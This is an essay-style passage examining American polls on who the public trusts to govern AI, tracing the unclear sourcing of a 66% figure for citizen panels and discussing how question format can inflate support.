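Surveys about AI have mostly left out citizen panels. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI. The choices included governments, private firms and two kinds of partnership, but no citizen body. The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers interpreted this answer as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted every institution on the list.

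In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), independent experts from outside government and the industry were the most trusted to regulate AI. A citizen panel would probably need to be seen working with such experts to win the same trust.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new group led by the politician Alex Bores. Voters of both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Few people would side with the billionaires, and voters who want the public to decide may want it to do so through Congress rather than a citizen assembly. AI ranked last among the poll's 13 issues, so a legislator who voted against a citizen assembly would probably lose few votes over it.

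### Where the 66% figure comes from

In support of GAIA, One Project cites the figure most directly relevant to citizen panels, that 66% of Americans want them to help set AI rules. The earliest known source is *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, a Fortune commentary published on 29 March 2026 by One Project's co-founder, Rosenstein (2026). Rosenstein and One Project both credit Blue Rose Research, but neither gives the question, sample size or survey date, and Blue Rose is not known to have published the wording. It is therefore unclear whether the question mentioned a lottery or specified the panels' powers.

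Rosenstein also writes that 79% of people worry that the government has no plan for jobs lost to AI. That number appears in Blue Rose Research's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which gives the question's wording and reports an online survey of 6,594 people on 11 March. The deck has no question about citizen panels, and it divides respondents into Harris, swing and Trump voters, whereas Rosenstein refers to Biden voters. The 66% may therefore come from an older survey, or he may have named the wrong candidate.

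Blue Rose says it works for the progressive community. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the deck as Democratic Party messaging and points to its last slide, which measures how much different videos increase support for Democrats. A pollster's politics are a good reason to ask for the wording of its questions, but they do not make its numbers wrong.

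The format of the question could matter as much as its wording. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by the policy group CSAIP, describes how Blue Rose tested 79 economic policies for the group. Respondents read a very short argument for and against each policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. It is unknown whether Blue Rose asked about citizen panels this way. If it did, a figure of 66% could include many people who were unsure. Suppose 50% of people support the panels, 25% oppose them and 25% are unsure. If the unsure people split in the same proportion as the others, a forced choice would show 67% in favour.

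In a more useful poll, respondents would read about a panel chosen by lottery that had refused to approve a model they wanted to use. They would then choose whether the panel, Congress, a regulator or the company should make the final decision.
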